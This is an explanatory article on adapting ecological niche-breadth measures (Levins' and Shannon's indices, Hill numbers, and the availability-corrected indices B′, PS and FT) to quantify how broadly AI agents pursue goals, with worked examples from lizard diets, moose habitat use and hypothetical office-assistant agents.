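# Measuring how broadly AI agents pursue goals with niche-breadth indices from ecology

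## What is niche breadth, and what would correspond to it in an AI agent?

Niche breadth is how wide a range of resources or conditions a species uses or can live in. Ecologists call a species with a narrow niche a specialist and one with a broad niche a generalist, and most species fall somewhere in between. The koala is a specialist because it eats almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, while the raccoon is a generalist that eats berries, insects, eggs and small animals and lives across most of North and Central America. Ecologists have several formulas that turn a record of what an animal eats, or where it lives, into a single number for breadth.

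AI agents, programs that act on their surroundings to bring about some result, can also vary in breadth, from a single job to hundreds. Researchers and lawmakers describe some AI systems as "general", and a measure of how broadly an agent pursues varied goals would give that description a quantitative basis. The ecological formulas could provide such a measure because they work on any list of categories with a share of activity in each, whether or not the categories are foods. Whether the result is meaningful for goals depends on how well an agent's goals correspond to a species' foods.

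### Habitat, role and space of conditions

The zoologist Joseph Grinnell brought the niche into ecological research in 1917 with a study of the California thrasher, a bird that lives in the underbrush of dry scrubland. He used the term to mean roughly a species' habitat, described in fine detail. Ten years later the ecologist Charles Elton defined an animal's niche as "its place in the biotic environment, its relations to food and enemies". Tawny owls in an oak wood and kestrels in open grassland both eat mice and other small animals, so Elton considered them to fill the same niche in different places. In *Defining and measuring ecological specialization*, Devictor, Clavel and colleagues (2010) describe Grinnell's niche as what a species needs and Elton's as what it does.

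The most influential definition of a niche is geometrical. Hutchinson (1957), in *Concluding Remarks*, started with one environmental variable, such as temperature, and marked the lowest and highest values at which a species can survive and reproduce. A second variable, such as humidity, turns that line into a rectangle (provided the two act independently), and a third turns it into a box. Hutchinson gave every relevant factor its own axis. The niche is the resulting region in a space of many dimensions, and each point in the region represents a state of the environment in which the species could persist indefinitely.

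Hutchinson acknowledged that his model simplifies. It treats every point inside the region as equally good, although real species have an optimum and do worse near the edges. It also assumes that the values of every variable can be ordered along a line, which is true of temperature but not of nesting materials or most goals. For example, "book a flight", "prove a theorem" and "write a poem" have no natural order.

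Definitions of the niche multiplied after that. *A gentle depilation of the niche* (Hurlbert, 1981) listed 26 definitions and verdicts, several from ecologists who wanted to drop the word. Justus (2019) still criticises the definitions, including Hutchinson's, for giving little guidance on how to put niches into models of competition. But measuring breadth requires only a list of categories and a record of use. Hurlbert proposed a definition that requires little more, in which the niche is the set of resources (energy, materials and sites) that an organism uses. Each category of food, habitat or condition in such a record is a resource state. For the raccoon, berries, insects, eggs and small animals would be four resource states.

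A species can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. *Niche Breadth* (Carscadden, Emery and colleagues, 2020) reviews the few studies that test whether breadth on one axis is correlated with breadth on another. Across hundreds of plants and animals, species with a wide temperature range also tend to have a wide rainfall range, but the link is weak. Clownfish species that live with many kinds of host tolerate a narrower range of temperature, acidity and salinity. In a group of knotweeds, breadth for soil moisture had no significant relation to breadth for nutrients. Calling a species a "generalist" therefore means little without naming the axis. The same applies to an AI agent, which might handle many subjects but only inside a web browser.

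### Where a species could live and where it does

Hutchinson also distinguished two niches that field observations alone do not separate. The fundamental niche is the whole range of conditions in which a species could persist. The realised niche is the part in which it still survives when a competitor is present. Later ecologists broadened both ideas. Carscadden and colleagues explain that the fundamental niche now also excludes the effects of predators, disease and helpful species that it can live without. They add that a species may be missing from part of its fundamental niche because it never reached a suitable place, or because the right conditions do not currently exist anywhere on the landscape.

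The standard example comes from Joseph Connell's 1961 study of two barnacles on rocky shores. *Chthamalus* lived only in the high, drier zone, but when Connell removed the other barnacle, *Balanus*, from the lower rocks, *Chthamalus* lived there as well. A survey of the shore would have recorded *Chthamalus* as a high-zone specialist, although it could live in both zones.

To find a species' fundamental niche, ecologists transplant organisms, raise them at a range of temperatures, or feed a herbivore one plant after another and measure its growth on each. Biological invasions serve as unplanned transplants because they can reveal that a species tolerates conditions it never occupied in its native range. Ecologists can determine the realised niche from field records alone.

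Carscadden and colleagues report that realised and fundamental niche breadth correlate strongly in conifers, but that the gap between them grows as the realised niche narrows. A narrow record of what a species uses is therefore the least reliable guide to what it could use. Part of the gap comes from opportunity, because a rare species meets few partners and few habitats. Models based only on each species' abundance have predicted the niche breadths of freshwater fish, and of parasites and their mammal hosts, reasonably well. Only controlled trials can distinguish a species that cannot use more partners or habitats from one that has not had the chance.

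Field records can also overstate niche breadth. Organisms are sometimes found in places where their population would die out without newcomers, and a count of presences includes these places like any other. Some plants also host fungi that help them through drought, which lets them spread into places where they could not otherwise survive.

### Agents, goals and the pursuit of goals

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them toward some result, its goal, without step-by-step instruction. It pursues that goal when its actions tend to bring the result about and change when something gets in the way. These definitions don't require the agent to have beliefs or desires like a person's. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also leaves such mental states out of its account.

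Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of agents from computer science and found four recurring properties. Autonomy is acting without outside direction, and efficacy is having a causal effect on the environment. Goal complexity is how hard a goal is to reach and how many subgoals it breaks into. Generality is the ability to work across different roles, contexts and tasks. It is the only one of the four not stated in every definition, so something can be an agent and still be very narrow.

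An AI agent can have complex goals without having broad ones. A self-driving Waymo car balances its route, obstacles, traffic law and the comfort of its passengers, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its goal complexity at 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. They rate its generality at only 2, because all those subgoals serve driving. The Go-playing program AlphaGo gets a 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets a 3, and so does the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although Claude could also operate a computer. These grades are coarse, as one would expect when systems are matched to verbal descriptions.

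In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) identified what ten definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this view, breadth is part of intelligence, so a program that wins every game of chess but can do nothing else has little intelligence.

The phrase refers to a range of environments, while the question about agents concerns a range of goals. In Legg and Hutter's framework the two are closely related. They considered building the goal into the agent, which would limit it to one, and explaining the goal in words, which would require the agent to understand language. They settled on a reward signal that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. Since the environment determines what earns reward, a wide range of environments includes a wide range of goals.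 But such an agent also has the same goal everywhere, which is to collect reward, just as a dog that has learned twenty tricks may want only the treat. Whether it has one goal or twenty depends on the level of description, and this is a problem for any list of goals.

### Three things "breadth" could mean for an agent

Suppose a shop deploys an agent that runs on a large language model and handles refunds and late parcels. The same model could translate a contract or debug a program, but the shop has instructed the agent not to, and customers rarely ask. There are at least three reasonable answers to how broad this agent is.

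*What the agent can achieve* is the range of goals at which it would succeed if someone set them. This corresponds to fundamental niche breadth, and researchers can test it much as they would in a feeding trial, by giving the agent many kinds of task and scoring the results. For the shop's agent, this range is probably very broad.

The range of goals an agent *does pursue when deployed* corresponds to realised niche breadth. It is measured from a log of the agent's activity, sorted into categories, and the shop's agent is narrow by this measure. Like field records, a log can contain goals outside the agent's capacity, because an agent may spend hours on something at which it always fails.

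The goals an agent would pursue if free to choose correspond to what ecologists call preference, which is what an animal takes when everything is equally within reach. Ecologists test preference by offering foods side by side, or estimate it by comparing what an animal uses with what its surroundings offer. Preference differs from the fundamental niche, because an animal may be able to live on a food it never picks when something better is available.

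The third meaning is the hardest to pin down for an agent. Hurlbert's "unconstrained niche" helps a little. It is the set of resources a species uses after one particular constraint, such as a competitor, a predator or a harsh temperature, is removed. The equivalent experiment would remove one of the shop's restrictions and observe what the agent does next. The result depends on which restriction is removed, and Hurlbert warned that the idea covers only immediate effects, since the rest of the system also responds to the change. A more basic problem is that an agent that only waits for requests leaves no record once the requests stop, and it is unclear whether such a system has a preference to measure. Measuring preference makes more sense for agents that set some of their own goals.

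People who disagree about whether a system is "general" can all be right, because each may mean a different item on this list. A breadth figure is therefore useless unless the report says which item it measures.

### The correspondence, item by item

| In ecology | For an AI agent | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Species | A model, in all its running copies | Copies start out identical, while members of a species vary |
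| Individual | One running agent, with its instructions and tools | Its owner can change the tools in a minute |
| Resource state | Goal category: one class of goals in the list over which breadth is computed | Goals have no obvious natural units |
| Use | Use share: the fraction of the agent's recorded activity in a goal category | Users largely decide it |
| Availability | Availability share: the fraction of all opportunities open to the agent in that category | Opportunities are harder to count than seeds or prey |
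| Fitness | Success at the goal | Success does not produce more agents in any direct way |

The bottom row is the weakest match. Animals that fail to feed themselves leave no offspring, so over many generations a species' diet comes to reflect what its members can live on. An agent's goals have no such link to the agent, because people usually assign them. The refund agent's "diet" therefore mostly reflects the shop, whereas the koala's diet is a property of koalas. Developers do keep some models and retire others, which is a kind of selection, but they may keep a model because it is cheap.

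Survival would be a poor measure for agents. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Success at the goal is a more sensible stand-in for fitness, though it can't be expected to behave like fitness.

In Grinnell's sense of the niche, which concerns what an organism needs, practically all agents are equally specialised, because they all need electricity and computer hardware. The interesting variation is in what agents do, which is closer to Elton's sense. Devictor and colleagues treat the range of a species' roles in its ecosystem as a form of specialisation, alongside the range of its requirements. But roles and goals, unlike food, are not consumed. A raccoon that eats an egg leaves one fewer for other animals, whereas an agent that answers a question does not usually leave one fewer for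 other agents.

Because of these gaps, ecology's formulas carry over to AI agents better than its theory does. Theory predicts that selection favours narrow niches in stable environments and broad ones in variable environments. Carscadden and colleagues cite an experiment in which populations of the bacterium *E. coli* lost some of their tolerance of freezing and thawing after generations in constant, benign conditions. There is no good reason to expect an agent's abilities to narrow in the same way after a year of handling refunds, unless someone retrains it on that work. The formulas can still describe how the agent's activity is spread, but ecology's explanation for that spread does not carry over with them.

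### What a rigorous measure has to do

According to Legg and Hutter, psychologists want an intelligence test to give about the same result when repeated, be free of the tester's bias, measure what it claims to measure, and predict something beyond the test itself. Four requirements for a breadth index follow from these properties and from the problems ecologists have had.

A niche-breadth index must mean the same thing for every agent being compared. Ecologists have often failed to keep their measures consistent in this way, and Devictor and colleagues complain that each publication on specialisation has virtually redefined the concept. With AI agents, it is also hard to define the unit being measured. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile when it is given other tools or another environment. Comparing a bare model with a fully equipped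 agent would therefore measure the difference in their equipment.

An index of breadth must not depend on arbitrary choices. Extending a field study to a larger area usually adds resources to the list, and that alone can raise a species' measured breadth. An agent's measured breadth can rise in the same way if its log is longer or its goals are divided more finely. If the order in which an index ranks two agents reverses between two reasonable lists of categories, it has not measured the breadth of either agent.

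A measure of an agent's niche breadth needs an error estimate, because breadth calculated from a short record of behaviour varies by chance, as scores on short intelligence tests do. If an agent's log holds twenty tasks, all about spreadsheets, the agent's true breadth could be small, or the log could cover an unusual week. The error estimate should show how far another twenty tasks might move the figure.

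Finally, a breadth index must predict something. IQ scores are taken seriously largely because they predict academic performance. Niche breadth has predictive value in ecology, where specialists are declining and face a higher risk of extinction than generalists. The type of breadth matters, since Carscadden and colleagues caution that fundamental and realised breadth can lead to opposite predictions about whether a species will invade new areas. For agents, the natural things to predict are success on a kind of task that was not in the record, or how far an agent's activity would spread after its owner lifted a restriction. An index that predicts neither would only summarise the log, which may be useful to the agent's owner but is no basis for calling the system general.

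## How do the Levins and Shannon indices turn a record of goals into a number?

Both indices are calculated from use shares (p), the fractions of recorded meals or tasks that fall in each category. In 1968 the ecologist Richard Levins suggested two ways to combine these shares into one measure of niche breadth, and Colwell and Futuyma (1971) set out both in *On the Measurement of Niche Breadth and Overlap*. Ecologists now call the first Levins' index (B). The second (H′) is usually named after Claude Shannon, who devised the formula for the study of communication.

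Both indices are highest when activity is spread equally over all categories and lowest when it all falls in one. Colwell and Futuyma take an equal spread to mean that a species does not discriminate among the resources, or that it needs them equally. That reading assumes the resources were equally easy to find, and neither formula corrects for differences in availability.

### Levins' index

Levins' index is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

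B = 1 / Σp²

Squaring shrinks small shares proportionally more than large ones, so the largest categories mostly determine the result. A share of 0.50 adds 0.25 to the sum, while a share of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. B equals n if an animal eats n foods equally, and 1 if it eats only one food.

*Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* (2021), a chapter of Charles Krebs's textbook on ecological methods, works through the calculation for the whiptail lizard of the southwestern United States. The data come from 1,975 lizards and cover 19 kinds of food. Termites made up 30.0% of the diet, insect larvae 18.1%, beetles 17.2% and grasshoppers 11.1%, and no other food reached 5%. The squares of the 19 shares add up to 0.1716, so B is 1/0.1716, or 5.83. The fifteen less common foods make up nearly a quarter of the diet but contribute only 4% of the sum of squares.

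The sum of squares is the chance that two items picked at random from the diet, with replacement, are the same kind of food. For the whiptail it is about 17%. B is the average number of pairs one would have to draw to get a matching pair, which is just under six for the whiptail. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) gives this interpretation for species in a community.

To put B on a scale from 0 to 1, ecologists subtract 1 and divide by the largest value this could take:

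standardised B = (B − 1) / (n − 1)

The whiptail's score is 4.83 divided by 18, or 0.27.

Krebs also describes a much cruder measure, the number of foods that exceed some cutoff, such as 5% of the diet. The whiptail has four such foods. This count is closely correlated with B among North American and Kalahari lizards, but the cutoff is arbitrary. A 5% cutoff excludes roaches, for example, which make up 4.8% of the whiptail's diet.

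### Shannon's index

Shannon's index replaces the squares with logarithms:

H′ = −Σ p ln p

The quantity −ln p is small for a common category and large for a rare one, and H′ is its average over everything in the record. Information theorists call H′ entropy and use it to measure uncertainty. Jost's 2006 article *Entropy and diversity* explains that, with logarithms to base 2, H′ is the minimum number of yes/no questions needed, on average, to identify a sampled species. This takes more questions when the record is spread more evenly over many categories.

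The whiptail's H′ is 2.10 with natural logarithms, or 3.03 in base 2. Its largest possible value is ln n, which it reaches when all n categories have equal shares, so dividing by ln n again gives a score from 0 to 1:

evenness = H′ / ln n

For 19 foods ln n is 2.94, and the whiptail's evenness is 0.71.

### Why the same diet scores 0.27 and 0.71

Both standardised scores run from 0 to 1 and come from the same 19 percentages, yet the Levins score suggests a fairly narrow diet and the Shannon score a fairly broad one. The gap has two causes, which we can separate by converting H′ into an equivalent number of equally used foods. Since n equally used foods have an H′ of ln n, an H′ of 2.10 corresponds to e^2.10, or about 8.2 foods. B is already a number of this kind, and here it is 5.8.

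The first reason is that Shannon's index gives more weight to rare foods, so its result is 8.2 foods and Levins' is 5.8. Standardising 8.2 in the same way as Levins' index gives (8.2 − 1)/18, or 0.40, so the extra weight raises the score from 0.27 to 0.40.

The larger part of the gap, from 0.40 to 0.71, comes from the logarithm. Evenness compares ln 8.2 with ln 19, and logarithms bring large numbers closer together. The effect grows with the length of the list. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (Jost, 2010) shows this with a series of communities whose effective number of species is half the actual number. Their evenness is 0.50 with 4 species, 0.67 with 8, 0.75 with 16 and 0.89 with 512. The standardised form of Levins' index would rise less, from 0.33 with 2 effective species out of 4 to 0.50 with 256 out of 512.

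Heip, Herman and Soetaert (1998), in *Indices of diversity and evenness*, say that an evenness index should not depend on the number of species, but Shannon's evenness index does in Jost's examples. They also report that ecologists have not agreed on which evenness index to use. Two agents' evenness scores are therefore hard to compare unless their goal lists are equally long.

### Agent A

Suppose Agent A, an office assistant, pursues goals in five categories. Out of every 100 tasks, 70 are software fixes, 15 are emails, 10 are travel bookings, 4 are spreadsheets and 1 is a translation.

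| Goal category | p | p² | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 0.70 | 0.4900 | 0.25 |
| Answering email | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.28 |
| Booking travel | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.23 |
| Preparing spreadsheets | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.13 |
| Translating | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.5242 | 0.94 |

Agent A's B is 1/0.5242, or 1.91, and its standardised score is 0.91/4, or 0.23. Its H′ is 0.94, and dividing by ln 5 (1.61) gives an evenness of 0.58. The two standardised scores are far apart again. Translation, a rare goal, accounts for 0.02% of the sum of squares but about 5% of H′, so the Shannon index gives it much more weight than the Levins index does.

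Suppose the list also had five categories in which Agent A pursues no goals, such as composing music. B and H′ would stay the same, because a share of zero adds nothing to either sum. However, n would rise from 5 to 10, and the standardised scores would fall to 0.10 and 0.41. Whoever writes the list can therefore lower an agent's standardised breadth by adding categories the agent never uses, even if its behaviour stays the same.

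The shares also depend on what the researcher counts. If translations are long, the 1% of Agent A's tasks that are translations could take up a quarter of its working hours. In *Discrimination of grasshopper (Orthoptera: Acrididae) diet and niche overlap*, McClenaghan, Gibson and colleagues (2015) identified the plants in grasshoppers' guts from DNA and computed both indices for four species. *Melanoplus bivittatus* had the broadest diet by Levins' index (2.90) and *Dissosteira carolina* only the third broadest (2.64), but *D. carolina* ranked first by Shannon's. However, they calculated Levins' index from each plant family's share of the DNA sequences, and Shannon's from the proportion of individual grasshoppers that had eaten each family. The disagreement might come from the formulas, the shares or both, so a comparison of indices needs to use the same shares in each.

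### Hill numbers

The two indices are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, showed that they belong with the plain count of categories in one continuous family of measures. Ecologists call its members Hill numbers:

D = (Σp^q)^(1/(1−q))

Each value of q gives a different member of the family, and a higher q gives rare goals less weight. For every q, D is an agent's effective number of goals, meaning the number of equally used goal categories that would give the same index value.

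- At q = 0, every share raised to the power 0 is 1, so the formula simply counts the categories in use. Agent A has 5.
- At q = 1, the exponent 1/(1−q) would require dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches e to the power H′. For Agent A this is 2.56.
- At q = 2, the formula becomes 1/Σp², which is Levins' index. Agent A's value is 1.91.

As q grows without limit, D approaches one divided by the share of the largest category. For Agent A this is 1/0.70, or 1.43. D falls as q rises unless all the categories in use have equal shares.

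Leinster uses the great apes to show how much the effective number of species can vary with q. There are eight species, but 99.99% of individual apes are human. The effective number is 8 at q = 0 and almost exactly 1 at nearly any other value of q. An agent that fixed software all year and did seven other kinds of task once each would have much the same profile.

There is also a mathematical case for using only this family. Leinster's lecture slides *Measuring diversity* list six properties that a measure of diversity should have and present a theorem that only Hill numbers have all six. One is that the order in which the categories are listed doesn't affect the result. Another is that adding a category with a share of zero doesn't change the result, which is not true of either standardised score. The theorem applies to a simple model that ignores how different the species are from one another.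 Such differences matter for goals too, because fixing two kinds of software bug is a narrower pair of goals than fixing bugs and booking travel.

### Doubling

Suppose that each of Agent A's goal categories contains two equally common kinds of task, such as email to customers and email to colleagues, and that a new list separates them. There are now ten categories, with shares of 0.35, 0.35, 0.075, 0.075 and so on. The pattern of activity is the same but with twice as many categories, so a sensible count of goals should double. All Hill numbers double in this case, and Agent A's values at q = 0, 1 and 2 become 10, 5.12 and 3.82.

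H′ rises by ln 2, or 0.69, whatever its starting value, instead of doubling. For Agent A, it rises 74%, from 0.94 to 1.63. For an agent with a hundred equally used categories, the same doubling would raise H′ by only 15%, from 4.61 to 5.30. Jost illustrates this with two communities of equally common species, one with 8 species and one with 16. The second is clearly twice as diverse, but their base-2 entropies are 3 and 4.

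Percentage changes in raw entropy can therefore be misleading. Leinster's slides give an example from Jost in which an asteroid hits a continent with a million equally common species and kills 90% of them. Shannon's index falls by 17%. The index falls further, by 21%, when a bird eats one of four equally common insect species in a patch of grass.

In another of the slides' examples, an oil company plans to destroy all life on half of a group of 16 islands, each with four species found nowhere else. The surviving half has 83% of the original entropy, so the company's lawyer can claim that 83% of the diversity will survive. But the destroyed half has the same entropy, so the environmentalists' lawyer can claim that 83% will be lost. With effective numbers, both lawyers would get 50%.

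Statements about agents carry the same risk. If an owner switched off half of an agent's 64 equally used goals, someone using raw entropy could report that the agent kept 83% of its breadth. Dividing goals into finer categories raises the effective number, so two agents' numbers are comparable only if they come from the same list of categories.

### Rankings that reverse

Agent C divides its work equally among three goal categories, so its effective number of goals is 3 at every q. The table compares Agent C with Agent A. It also compares two lizards from Krebs's table, the whiptail and the side-blotched lizard.

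| | Agent A | Agent C | Whiptail | Side-blotched lizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 5 | 3 | 19 | 18 |
| q = 1 | 2.56 | 3 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| q = 2 | 1.91 | 3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| No limit on q | 1.43 | 3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Agent A is broader at q = 0, because it pursues five kinds of goal and Agent C pursues three. The ranking reverses at a q of about 0.7, and at q = 2 Agent C is broader because Agent A spends most of its effort on software. Both rankings are correct. The first compares how many kinds of goal the agents pursue, and the second compares how they spread their effort.

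The ranking of the two lizards reverses in the same way. At q = 0, the whiptail has the broader diet because it eats one more kind of food, scorpions. That lead is fragile, since scorpions make up only 1.3% of its diet and the sample had about twice as many whiptails as side-blotched lizards (1,975 against 944). At every other value of q in the table, the side-blotched lizard has the broader diet because it depends less on any single food.

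Such reversals are common in field data. Leinster cites a survey of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. In at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, the site that is more diverse at one value of q is less diverse at another.

With so many measures available, a researcher could also choose, "consciously or not", the one that best supports a conclusion. A company could report q = 0 to make its agent look general, or q = 2 to make it look narrow. Leinster recommends plotting D against q for each community, which shows the results for every weighting. If one agent's curve is above the other's at every q, that agent is broader however rare goals are weighted. If the curves cross, which agent is broader depends on q, so the comparison is meaningful only for a stated q.

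### Does Shannon's index mean anything?

Some ecologists have doubted whether H′ measures anything real. In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), Hurlbert complained that no one had specified what a "number of bits per individual" means to the animals in a community. Many other formulas would also give their lowest value when all individuals belong to one species and their highest when each belongs to a different species. He pointed out that two indices can rank the same communities in opposite orders, and proposed abandoning the term "species diversity". According to Krebs, Hurlbert argued again in 1978 that Shannon's index has no simple ecological interpretation, and preferred Levins' index for measuring niche breadth.

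Hurlbert had no such objection to 1/Σp². The sum of squares, Σp², is the chance that an animal's next two encounters are with the same species, which could matter to a fox or a leaf-eating insect. The reciprocal converts that chance into a number of equally common species.

Jost replied that diversity is meaningful but that ecologists had confused it with the indices that measure it. The radius of a sphere is an index of its volume, but an engineer who substituted one for the other would get dangerously wrong answers. Similarly, H′ is an index of diversity, and e to the power H′ is the diversity itself, in the same units as 1/Σp². Jost also argued that q = 1 is special because it is the only value that weights each species exactly by its frequency, without favouring rare or common ones.

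This reply deals with the complaint about units, but the reversals remain because converting the indices to effective numbers doesn't change their rankings. It also doesn't give H′ a biological meaning for a lizard. For an agent, however, interpreting H′ as a number of questions is useful, because a supervisor may want to know how predictable the agent's next task is. The supervisor could identify Agent A's next task by asking whether it is a software fix, then an email, then a travel booking, then a spreadsheet. This takes 1.5 questions on average, and the theoretical minimum is Agent A's H′ in base 2, which is 1.36.

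The choice between the two indices is then mostly a choice of weights. Petraitis (1981), in *Algebraic and Graphical Relationships Among Niche Breadth Measures*, found that a single function similar to Hill's describes five measures of niche breadth, including Levins' index and one of Hurlbert's that takes availability into account. Petraitis concluded that the right measure depends on how the researcher wants to weight the data. An owner who wants to know what an agent mostly does could reasonably use q = 2, and Agent A's occasional translation would barely affect the figure. An auditor looking for activity outside an agent's permitted purpose would want a q close to 0, since that 1% of tasks could be the activity they are looking for.

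## How should the opportunities open to an agent enter the measure?

Agent A scores low on breadth because 70% of its tasks are software fixes. It may be choosing software fixes from a varied stream of requests, or people may mostly be asking it for them. The agent itself is specialised only in the first case. Levins' and Shannon's indices are the same in both cases because they are calculated only from the tasks the agent did, not the tasks it could have done.

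Ecologists face the same problem when they measure diets. Sherry (1990), in *When Are Birds Dietarily Specialized?*, separates a bird's short-term response to the food around it from the longer-term, inherited constraints on what its species eats, and a list of meals reflects both. Devictor and colleagues therefore describe the simple indices as an obscure mixture of true specialisation and the distribution of resources.

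Levins' index can hide a preference because it ignores how much of each habitat is available. In the winter of 1971–72, researchers in Minnesota counted 117 moose tracks on and around burned land, and *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* reprints the counts. Forest had 34% of the tracks, the forest edge 26%, the interior of the burn 21% and the edge of the burn 19%. Levins' index for these shares is 3.8 out of a possible 4, so the moose look like almost perfect generalists. But the two edge habitats had 44% of the tracks on only about 20% of the area, so the moose were favouring edges.

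### Three corrected indices

An availability-corrected index compares use shares (p) with availability shares (a), the fractions of all opportunities that fall in each category. Ecologists mainly use three such indices:

- Hurlbert's B′ = 1 / Σ(p²/a)
- Smith's FT = Σ√(p × a)
- proportional similarity, PS = Σ min(p, a), which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category

All three equal 1 when the animal or agent uses every category in proportion to its availability, and they fall as use and availability diverge. For the moose, B′ is 0.73, PS is 0.76 and FT is 0.97. If every category is equally available, B′ is Levins' index divided by the number of categories.

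Hurlbert proposed B′ in 1978. In *Measuring specialization in species interaction networks*, Blüthgen, Menzel and Blüthgen (2006) restate his reasoning that a species that uses all resources in proportion to their abundance is more opportunistic than one that uses rare resources disproportionately. If abundances differ a lot, an index that ignores them can be highly misleading.

Petraitis (1979), in *Likelihood Measures of Niche Breadth and Overlap*, objected that earlier measures assume all resources are equally available, which field studies don't justify. He proposed calculating how likely a species' recorded use would be if it drew at random on the resources around it. Feinsinger and colleagues, who suggested PS as a measure of breadth in 1981, were also concerned that indices uncorrected for availability cannot distinguish a species with strong preferences from one that takes resources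 as they occur.

### Agents A and B

Suppose that Agent A receives requests in the same shares as its activity, from 70% for software down to 1% for translation. Since p equals a in every category, Σ(p²/a) equals Σp, which is 1. B′, PS and FT are therefore all 1, the highest possible breadth, whereas Agent A's standardised Levins score was 0.23.

Agent B receives the same requests but gives each of the five goals 20% of its tasks. Only 10 of the 1,000 requests are translations, so even if it accepts all of those, it can accept only 10 from each of the other categories and must turn away the remaining 950. Agent B scores the maximum of 5 on Levins' index. Its corrected scores are 0.17 for B′, 0.50 for PS and 0.82 for FT.

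The three indices differ so widely because they weight rare opportunities differently. Each can be rewritten as a sum of mismatches between p and a, one per category. The table shows how much each category contributes to Agent B's total mismatch.

| Goal category | a | p | PS | FT | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 0.70 | 0.20 | 50% | 43% | 8% |
| Answering email | 0.15 | 0.20 | 5% | 1% | 0% |
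| Booking travel | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Preparing spreadsheets | 0.04 | 0.20 | 16% | 17% | 14% |
| Translating | 0.01 | 0.20 | 19% | 34% | 76% |

PS counts differences in percentage points, so the missing software tasks affect it most. Agent B would have to move half its tasks to other categories to match the requests, so its PS is 0.50. B′ is one divided by the average, over all the agent's tasks, of p/a for the task's category. Translation is 20 times as common in Agent B's work as in its requests, and that ratio alone lowers B′ to 0.17. FT uses square roots, which shrink large ratios, so its value falls between the other two.

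Smith preferred FT for this reason. He objected that B′ is too sensitive to an animal's treatment of rare resources, and that PS gives them too little weight. The first objection is serious for agents. If translations made up 2% of the requests instead of 1%, a difference of one request in a sample of 100, and software made up 69%, Agent B's B′ would rise from 0.17 to 0.27. PS would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51, and FT from 0.82 to 0.84.

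FT also has a known sampling distribution, which gives a simple confidence interval for large samples. If Agent B's score came from 100 independent tasks, the 95% interval would be 0.76 to 0.87. This interval assumes that the availability shares are exact, which is rarely true.

The weighting works much like q in the Hill numbers. Adding availability to Hill's formula gives

(Σ p^q a^(1−q))^(1/(1−q))

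which equals B′ at q = 2 and the square of FT at q = ½. (PS does not belong to this family.) At q = 0 it is the share of all opportunities that lie in categories the agent uses at all. Agent B scores 1 at q = 0, 0.68 at q = ½, 0.42 at q = 1 and 0.17 at q = 2.

The value at q = 1 answers Petraitis's question. It compares the likelihood of Agent B's log under a random draw from the requests with its likelihood under a draw with five equally likely outcomes. Each task in the log multiplies the ratio of the first likelihood to the second by 0.42 on average. After 100 tasks the ratio is below one in 10^37, so a random draw from the requests did not produce the even spread. Blüthgen and colleagues base their index of specialisation on the logarithmic form of this comparison, called the Kullback–Leibler distance.

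An agent that accepted every software request and refused everything else would score 0.70 on B′ and on PS, and 0.84 on FT. It would score higher than Agent B on all three, although it pursues one kind of goal and Agent B pursues five. This is because a corrected index measures how little an agent selects among its opportunities rather than how varied its goals are. The software-only agent turns away 30% of its requests, while Agent B turns away 95%.

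### What "available" could mean

Colwell and Futuyma joked that one could call the koala a generalist among eucalyptus leaves and the Virginia opossum a specialist in garbage. These labels depend on which resources are counted as available. The koala looks broad if only eucalyptus leaves are counted and narrow if all leaves are. For an agent, there are at least three candidate sets of opportunities to count.

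One possible measure of an agent's opportunities is the stream of requests it receives, which is convenient because the log usually contains it. Comparing the agent's activity with these requests shows whether it favours some over others. But an agent that accepts every request scores 1 whatever people ask for, so a chess program that receives only requests for chess moves would have the highest possible breadth. The requests also depend on the agent. If users stop asking for translations after a few bad ones, translation disappears from both the activity and the requests, and the index no longer reflects the agent's weakness at translation.

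Another menu is everything the agent's tools and permissions allow. A payroll system in the office is unavailable to an agent without a password. Hurlbert made a similar point about animals, that a resource's availability depends on conditions such as temperature and predators, and on how well the species can cope with them. But permissions have no frequencies, since access to a calendar or a code repository doesn't come with a number of opportunities. Counting each permitted category once is simple, but the result then depends on how finely someone has divided the goals.

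The widest set of opportunities is all the tasks in an economy. This is probably closest to what people mean when they call a system general, but it includes work that nobody has asked the agent to do. It also requires a census of tasks, and a small office assistant will always score close to zero.

The table below uses an imaginary economy. Agent A's five categories make up 5% of that economy's tasks, in the same proportions as the requests.

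| Opportunities counted | Question answered | B′ of Agent A | B′ of Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | Does the agent favour some requests over others? | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| The five permitted categories, counted equally | Does it spread its work over what it is allowed to do? | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| All tasks in the economy | Does its work have the same mix as the economy's? | 0.05 | 0.01 |

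Agent A is broader than Agent B in the first row and narrower in the second, although each agent's log is the same in both rows. The rankings by PS and FT reverse in the same way. The choice of menu therefore determines what the index measures, and an index value has no meaning unless the menu is stated.

Counting or excluding a single doubtful resource can reverse a finding. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* gives a made-up example that Douglas Johnson published in 1980. An animal's diet is 2% food x, 43% food y and 55% food z, while its surroundings contain 60% x, 30% y and 10% z. The animal seems to prefer y, which makes up more of its diet than of the supply. If the ecologist decides that x was never food and drops it, y makes up 44% of the diet but 75% of the supply, and the animal now seems to avoid it. B′ for the whole diet rises from 0.27 to 0.66. For an agent, x could be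 phone calls that reach the office but that the agent almost never answers. The researcher has to judge whether these calls were opportunities, and the finding about y depends on that judgement.

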